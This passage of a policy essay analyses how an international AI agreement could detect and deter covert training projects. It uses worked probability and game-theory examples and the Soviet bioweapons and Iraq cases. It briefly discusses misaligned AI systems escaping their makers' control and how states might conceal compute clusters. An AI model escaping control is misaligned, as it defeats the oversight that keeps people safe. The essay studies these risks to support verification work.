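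Scher catalogues 28 measures and judges whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against covert projects. The United States pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Similar payments could supplement the asylum that the strictest draft already offers whistleblowers.

The risk that someone will report a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 10% with 100 people and 63% with 1,000. The 0.1% is made up for illustration, and the real figure could be lower because a government would pick people it trusted and watch them closely. Still, a project that had to grow from 100 people to 1,000 would be much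 more likely to be reported.

Scher's other measures against covert projects include interviews with researchers, sting operations and international search warrants. He admits that lie detectors are scientifically doubtful but thinks even a weak signal could help investigators decide where to look. The search warrants could be modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which no member has ever used. Scher also warns that governments could misuse several of these powers for surveillance or political repression. Whistleblower protection carries much less of that risk.

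Verification that relies on people could become less effective if AI systems could do most AI research themselves. A covert project would then need chips but few human experts, so there would be fewer people to recruit, interview or persuade to come forward. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification, especially if AI systems with this ability exist before an agreement begins. At declared sites, automation would help inspectors in one way, because people object less to intensive monitoring of an AI system than of a person.

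### What an alarm proves

A tip or a satellite image rarely settles whether a state has cheated. Suppose inspectors assess 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 5%, or 50, are real violations. Their method raises an alarm at 90% of the real violations and, mistakenly, at 10% of the innocent sites. It produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%.

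An alarm therefore raises the probability of a violation from 5% to 32%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.6%. A 32% probability is easily enough to justify a visit but would be a poor basis for bombing a building.

The share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate and on how rare violations are. If inspectors cut the false alarm rate to 1%, 83% of alarms would be real. But if they used the original method to scan every building in a country, and one in 10,000 held a hidden cluster, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. So satellite images work better as a first filter, or as a check on a tip, than as evidence by themselves.

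A second method with the same error rates would raise the probability from 32% to 81%, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the first method's. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent. That is fairly plausible at 10 MW but less so at 1 MW, because their examples of innocent buildings overlap between the two methods. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have chillers that look like a data centre's and also use a lot of power around the clock, so both methods could flag the same building. A report from an employee is more useful as a second source, because a supermarket's staff would have no reason to claim that it was training an AI model.

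The same problem arose in the 1963 test ban talks, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley explains that better instruments did not settle how much doubt was acceptable. Opponents of a full ban emphasised that a state could in theory muffle a test, while supporters emphasised how difficult that would be, and both had real technical arguments. Daley expects the same dispute over a compute threshold, with some critics treating every imaginable violation as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. He suggests that experts from both sides test detection methods together before governments commit to positions. A similar group spent two decades preparing the methods later used for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Daley thinks the work on AI would need much faster cycles.

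### Why inspectors cannot simply look harder

More intrusive inspections would reduce false alarms and missed violations, but they may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this transparency-security trade-off helps explain why arms control is so rare. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible, even if both would prefer mutual limits to a race.

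Daley applies the argument to AI. The problem is worst where outsiders cannot learn enough from a distance and where permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building. Missile silos are relatively easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and useful for little else. Biological weapons are hard to monitor because a fermenter can make beer or vaccines as well as a weapon. AI data centres fall in between because they are large and conspicuous, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who checked how those chips were used could also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites its armed forces relied on.

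Sensors and automated analysis can replace some inspection visits, but they do not necessarily make verification easier. A program that can detect a banned run from power and chip records can also infer other things from them, such as how often a laboratory starts new experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival with better AI might extract from stored records years later, so it may release less data. That would leave the other side less certain and lead it to ask for more access. Daley proposes what he calls filterability, in which the monitoring system shows inspectors whether the state is complying and as little else as possible, and lets the state check what they received. Scher's automated code reviews would work this way, reporting only suspected violations. Daley notes that researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown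 that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

Filtering is also hardest for hidden sites, because inspectors have no machine to attach a filter to and must look inside buildings. Barnett warns that states may refuse to open military data centres and classified research programmes whether or not they contain anything forbidden. This makes a refusal weaker evidence of a violation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a military base contains a forbidden cluster, and a government hiding one would always refuse an inspection. If honest governments refused half the time to protect other secrets, a refusal would raise the probability only to about 10%. If inspections exposed so few other secrets that honest governments refused only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise it to 51%.

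## Whether the distinction holds when development is covert

If a state hides a project until its model is finished, other states may find out too late to change its conduct. That suggests an AI agreement should aim only at prevention. If a state can hide a project permanently, threats may not deter it, which suggests that states will keep an agreement only if they want to anyway. Either conclusion would make the distinction between deterrence and compliance much less useful, because at most one of the two goals would be achievable.

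### The argument for prevention alone

The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can verify that a state has deleted a trained model.
2. Other states usually discover covert projects late.
3. Pressure works only on violations that other states have found and that the violator can undo.

If all three are true, seeking compliance from a state with a covert project is pointless, and enforcers should put all their effort into preventing such projects.

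The premise about deletion is the strongest. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded everything the chips did, someone might extract the weights through a side channel, for example by measuring a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than any thief because it has the hardware on site. Once a dangerous model exists, Barnett proposes that other states should at a minimum monitor what the developer runs on its chips, but he concedes that copies may have been moved elsewhere before monitoring began.

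The danger from a surviving copy of a secret model depends on how capable the model is compared with public ones. The strictest draft's ceiling is low enough that some forbidden models would be weaker than ones anyone can already download, and a surviving copy of one of these would do little harm. A secret model well ahead of the public ones would be much more worrying, and it would keep its lead longer under an agreement than in a race because nobody else could lawfully train a better one.

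A state that keeps the weights still needs chips to use them because, as Harack and colleagues point out, AI can be developed and deployed only on computing hardware. Suppose one chip can run ten copies of a model at a useful speed. A violator with 10,000 chips could run 100,000 copies. If it had to give up all but 16 chips, the most that the strictest draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility, it could run only 160. That would be a severe loss to a government that wanted the model for its economy or for intelligence analysis, but would matter much less to one that needed a few copies to help design a weapon. Barnett also warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms just by running, which would make the remaining chips more useful.

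### The stages of a violation

A violator usually has to obtain chips, prepare a site and assemble a team before it can train anything. Other states could discover the project at any of these stages, so covert projects are not necessarily found late. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for AI developers, data centres and chip producers, which correspond roughly to these stages.

| Stage | What might reveal it | How the state could correct it | What would remain |
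|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | Gaps in factory or sales records | Register the chips or hand them over | Nothing, if inspectors can account for every chip |
| Hidden site | Satellite images, power supply, contractors | Open the site to inspectors or dismantle it | An empty building |
| Secret team | Whistleblowers, recruitment, research notes | Disband the team and let inspectors interview its members | What the members have learned |
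| Training run | Staff, power use, a surprise visit | Stop the run and surrender the chips | Perhaps copies of a partly trained model |
| Finished model | Leaks, or unexplained new capabilities | Surrender the chips and accept monitoring | Copies of the weights |

Barnett's analysis supports the view that most of these stages are reversible. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of those last five concern dangerous models that somebody has already built or released, and the other two are advances in algorithms and in the basic approach to AI. He thinks governments could undo the placement of chips in hidden facilities more easily than the spread of chips around the world, though it would take a lot of political will. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise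 assume that enforcers would monitor or dismantle a hidden site once they found it.

Several small chances of early detection can add up. If inspectors had a 20% chance of noticing the missing chips, a 20% chance of noticing the site and a 20% chance of learning about the team, and these chances were independent, they would discover about 49% of projects before training began. A training run lasting only a few days would add very little to that figure.

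However, a state that already owned undeclared chips when it joined would not have to divert any. A site's power use might not reveal it either. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough in principle for a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s. The research team may be harder to hide. Scher observes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so a search of their computers might turn up evidence even if they had already moved the chips.

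The premise about pressure is mostly right, but a violation can be partly reversed. A government that cannot prove it has deleted a model can still surrender the chips it would need to train the next one. The argument for prevention alone therefore supports the narrower conclusion that other states can completely undo a violation until the training run ends, and after that can only limit what the violator does with the model.

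### The argument for self-interest

The opposite argument is that threats do little to prevent covert development. A government fears punishment only if it expects to be caught, and nobody can reliably find a small covert project. States will therefore follow the rules when unobserved only if they have their own reasons to, such as fear of losing control of the system they built. Unlike fear of sanctions, this fear doesn't depend on detection, because a hidden system could escape control just as easily as a declared one.

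Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out when such a fear would be enough. In their model, two states each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. They measure that harm against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. The result also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser and how uncertain the technology is.

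If both states consider an AI catastrophe bad enough, each pauses development whatever the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause too, so inspections could help by reassuring each about the other. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races, because racing is the weaker state's only chance to overtake. If both fear losing the race more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.

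Whether a state holds back can depend heavily on how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to a state, a successful breakout is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is 15%, breaking out is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. This is less than 0.5, and the state holds back, if C is greater than about 2.3. If they think the risk is only 1%, C must be greater than 49. Two governments that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about how likely it is.

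Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is increasing, citing open letters from AI researchers and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. Polls are weak evidence about what a government would do in secret, since voters wouldn't know about a covert project.

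*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that experts also disagree on whether people would notice a misaligned system (one with goals its makers did not intend) before it took control. A government that wanted to build superintelligence could easily find respected scientists to reassure it. Scher and colleagues allow military action partly because they want deterrence to work even on leaders who wrongly believe that recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

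### How much detection is enough

Deterrence can work without certain detection if the chance of detection is high enough. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), 32% is enough. Two countries agree to pause AI development, and each can secretly resume. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If one country catches the other in time, it restarts its own programme and they race.

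The violator therefore gains 0.7 if a breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other country detects it in time. By the earlier deterrence condition, the chance of timely detection has to be at least 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. The 49% chance of finding a project before training would be more than enough.

The required chance of detection is as low as 32% because Gan's example makes breaking out only slightly better than restraint. If a breakout were worth 12.5 instead of 3.2, the required chance would rise to 87%. Even if a 32% chance of detection deterred a calculating government, a reckless one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

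Fear of AI can also weaken a threat to restart development. In one scenario Gan models, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat is not believable until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Sanctions and chip bans avoid this problem because they do not require the enforcer to build anything dangerous.

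Self-interest and deterrence are therefore better treated as complementary. A government that is fairly worried about losing control of AI gains less from cheating, so a smaller chance of detection will deter it than would deter a government that is not worried at all. But the chance of detection will probably shrink as better algorithms make hidden projects smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects also became resistant to sabotage, deterrence might come to depend on threats of missile strikes.

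### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, took effect in 1975. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the original British draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. In late 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme.

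The Soviet biological weapons programme included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight plants could begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. These plants were a violation, and they also gave the Soviet Union breakout capacity, because it could keep them on standby instead of stockpiling all the weapons it might want in a war.

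Britain and the United States got a detailed account from inside the programme only in October 1989, when the director of a major research facility defected, more than 14 years after the treaty entered into force. The programme evidently was not exposed quickly despite its size, which is discouraging for anyone who expects large AI teams to produce whistleblowers. But the Soviet Union was a closed society, and the treaty gave its scientists neither protection nor inspectors they could safely talk to.

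After the defection, other governments knew about a violation that was still largely reversible. British and American officials pressed Soviet leaders as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to end the programme, but failed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* describes documents showing that Soviet officials decided to continue the concealment. Mikhail Gorbachev held out even though he had agreed in 1989 to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, another violation. One difference was that satellites could photograph the radar, while the laboratories could pass for civilian ones.

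Leitenberg also emphasises Gorbachev's political weakness in those years. Gorbachev knew the programme existed, but military officials habitually lied to him and the rest of the leadership about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it, but left in place the officials who had run the programme. A government's promise to change course may therefore be unreliable if the government does not control the people who would have to carry it out.

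In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities to Britain and the United States. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. American and European programmes did gain access to the civilian sites, in return for paying to convert them to legitimate work. Assistance therefore achieved some compliance where the managers wanted money and new work, but it did not open the military sites. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Russia denies any illegal work and that Western officials still have doubts.

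The Soviet case mostly shows what happens without inspections, though it is often cited as a warning against trusting threats to stop hidden projects. The Soviet Union had little reason to expect that others would detect its violation early, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a state would behave under a treaty that gave inspectors a good chance of finding one. The case is stronger evidence against the view that self-interest is enough to restrain states. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, but Soviet leaders considered the same kind of weapon and decided to build much more of it.

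Soviet misconceptions about the United States may have made matters worse. The FBI and the US Army had fed Soviet intelligence false reports about American weapons research, and for a time after 1969 these included a claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg concludes that this disinformation did not cause the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports his and Raymond Zilinskas's view that a false belief in American cheating may have led to a massive expansion of anthrax production. Both could be true if Soviet leaders had already decided to cheat and the false belief then led them to do so on a larger scale. Inspections could have let the United States show that it had stopped.

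### Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed

Iraq had the opposite problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, it was under sanctions and had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It secretly destroyed its weapons that summer and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a research seminar announcement. But Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with inspectors in August 1995.

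Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that if Iraq's leaders revealed more about their past weapons, other governments would be less likely to lift the sanctions, but if they continued to deny everything, the sanctions would also stay. Saddam also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out his policy, so an order to cooperate did not guarantee that every official would hand over his papers. Outsiders could not tell whether a document was missing because Iraq was hiding a weapon or because an official was afraid to hand it over.

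Iraq saw almost no chance of relief if it complied, so even very heavy sanctions gave it little reason to reveal anything. The pressure probably did help to disarm the country, but other governments lacked the evidence they needed to recognise this and stop punishing Iraq.

Historians disagree about whether better evidence that Iraq had disarmed would have prevented the American invasion in 2003. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, so convincing proof of disarmament might have prevented the war. The hegemony school holds that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case the United States might have invaded even with such proof.

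A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva argues, much as the security school does, that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, which US leaders thought would quickly shift the balance of power. If so, suspicion alone was enough to cause the most extreme form of disruption against a programme that no longer existed. Governments that fear a rival's superintelligence could make the same mistake, and might believe they had even less time to check.

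Another post on Duck of Minerva explains how inspections can help even if they cannot cover a whole country. Inspectors close off the cheapest places to build weapons. Cheating then costs more, so a state's promise not to cheat is easier to believe, and others can offer it a deal with more confidence. Similarly, monitoring declared data centres would force a violator to use hidden ones that are smaller, slower or more expensive. The post adds that Saddam had reason to think he could get away with obstruction, since the United States had answered a decade of violations with only occasional air strikes.

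A state that had trained a forbidden AI model could be permanently in Iraq's position, unable to prove that it had disarmed. Iraq could have destroyed its weapons in front of inspectors, but an AI violator could not prove deletion that way, so sanctions that required such proof would never end. Sanctions relief should therefore depend on things that inspectors can verify, such as the surrender of chips and access to sites and staff.

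### The same hidden cluster, found early and late

Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100-equivalents and begins a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 29 days. Under the strictest draft agreement, the run passes the ceiling on the third day. If inspectors find the site on day 20, the run will be about 70% complete.

The finished model does not exist yet, so enforcers can still achieve both goals by getting the government to switch off the chips. The government can then surrender them and explain where they came from. Inspectors should also look for saved copies of the partly trained model. If the government had another 1,000 chips elsewhere, a copy would let it finish the run in about 90 days instead of 290 days from the beginning.

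If the government refuses to switch off the chips, the two goals conflict. Enforcers have nine days before the model is finished, too little time for sanctions to work. If their main goal is to prevent the model from being completed, they would have to consider cutting the site's power or attacking it. If it is to bring the government back into compliance, they might prefer to keep talking, since an attack could end its cooperation. The refusal at least makes the government's intentions clearer, because a government that had made an honest mistake would not need to keep the chips running.

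Suppose inspectors find the site a month after training has finished. Deterrence has failed for this model, and the government has had a month to copy the weights and run the model on the same chips. Other states still have good reason to demand the chips. They could also ask to test the model, because they would need to know whether it was slightly better than public models or far more dangerous.

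Demanding deletion would do some good even without proof, because an official who later used the model would be breaking an explicit order. But sanctions relief should not depend on deletion. A split penalty would suit this case. The heaviest sanctions would end once the chips were gone, while closer inspections would continue in case copies of the model remained.

### A state that stays weeks from breakout

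A third state, B, keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents in declared data centres, where they run inference for customers and inspectors monitor them. If B expelled the inspectors and began training, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Its neighbours fear a model trained with that much compute, but B has not broken any rule.

The compliance goal is of little use here because state B has no breach to correct. The threat of punishment still applies to a future breakout. Other states would notice immediately if state B expelled inspectors, so the difficulty is responding within 29 days. They would need to have decided on their response in advance, and state B would need to believe that they would carry it out.

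An agreement could allow more time for a response by limiting capacity as well as use. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this by restricting uranium stocks and centrifuges. The speed limits proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would have a similar effect. A cluster would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the first limit and about 290 days at the second. These limits apply to each cluster, though, so a state with many clusters could shorten the time by linking them. A state that exceeds a limit on capacity can also correct the breach by giving up chips, long before it trains anything.

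Gan's model shows how countries can get closer to breakout without cheating, and how this can undermine an agreement. Both countries in the model stop advancing their AI, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster the country that is behind could catch up if it secretly resumed development. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year of perfect adherence, and 5.7 months after two years, even though the gap between the two countries' systems stays the same.

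As this response window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to keep the same chance of timely detection. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months, or after about 11 months if a country needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least 31.8 months of a planned 36-month pause. Committing to equal safety research also makes cooperation more valuable, which extends the agreement in the main example from about 19 months to 25.5.

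Deterrence is harder between countries that are closer in strength. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind in capability could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That matters for an agreement between the United States and China if they are nearly level.

These dates come from invented payoffs and an assumed rate of chip growth, so they are not forecasts. The model also counts being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's main scenario, a follower developing in secret would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first. If only the final winner mattered, the follower would gain much less from cheating. The basic mechanism is still convincing. The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips, so an agreement that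 froze their total capacity would remove the main cause.

### Thresholds with a safety margin

Drafters could also set the legal limit well below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and the agreement bans training above 10^24. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the limit in about three days but would need 290 days to reach the danger level. Other states would have more than nine months to find and correct the breach while any surviving model was still fairly harmless.

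This margin lets enforcers pursue both goals. Below the danger level, they can treat a breach as correctable and offer substantial relief in return for cooperation. As a training run approaches that level, they can put prevention first and prepare to stop the run by force if necessary. Penalties should rise as the run gets closer to the danger level. Otherwise, a government might expect to train to just below it and face only a light penalty if caught.

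A margin between the ceiling and the danger level gives less protection against larger clusters. A violator with 100,000 chips would cross it in about 29 days, and one with a million chips in about three. Low thresholds therefore work best alongside tracking and limits on declared capacity, which keep violators from obtaining very large clusters.

Better algorithms also shrink the margin. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls threefold each year, a hundredfold margin disappears in about four years. If it falls tenfold each year, the margin lasts two years, and if it falls sixtyfold, about 13 months. If research restrictions slowed a threefold annual improvement to about 1.12-fold, as in the earlier example of a 90% cut in research effort, the margin would last about 42 years.

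The main difficulty is that nobody knows at what point models become dangerous. Barnett writes that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and therefore recommends acting early. That uncertainty makes a low ceiling sensible, but some governments would reasonably ask why they should accept intrusive inspections to prevent models that are probably harmless.

### An agreement that aims only at warning

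The United States and China could also settle for each knowing what the other is building. Daley considers an agreement under which each side would declare any training run above a compute threshold in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing larger models. He calls this a weaker bargain than a limit on capability, but thinks it could reduce the danger of surprise and the harm it would cause while competition continued.

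Under such an agreement, the violation would be failing to declare a training run. Even after the run had finished, a government could partly correct this by admitting that the model existed and opening the records, without having to prove that it had deleted anything. The correction would still come too late if the government had already used the model for a surprise attack or gained a lead that its rival could not close.

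A government would also gain less from breaching a duty to declare than from breaching a ban. It could train the same model openly, so secrecy would bring it only the advantage of surprise. Suppose a secret model is worth 10 more to a government than no model, but only 2 more than a declared one. With a penalty of 5, the chance of timely detection must exceed 67% to deter cheating under a ban, but only 29% under a duty to declare. Daley suggests graduated consequences such as closer inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets. Those penalties might be enough to deter a breach with such a modest gain, though they would be weak against one that could bring a decisive advantage.

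Warning is much less useful if the main fear is losing control of AI. A declared system could escape just as a secret one could, and advance notice would help only if someone was willing to stop the run. Notice could also increase the risk of sabotage by showing a rival when and where to strike. The agreement would need rules about what each side could do with the information.

It may also be hard to interest the leading country in the bargain. Daley expects it to work best when neither side thinks a temporary lead will become permanent. If the leader thought its next model would give it a lasting advantage, it would have a strong reason to hide that model, and its rival would have an equally strong reason to want the warning.
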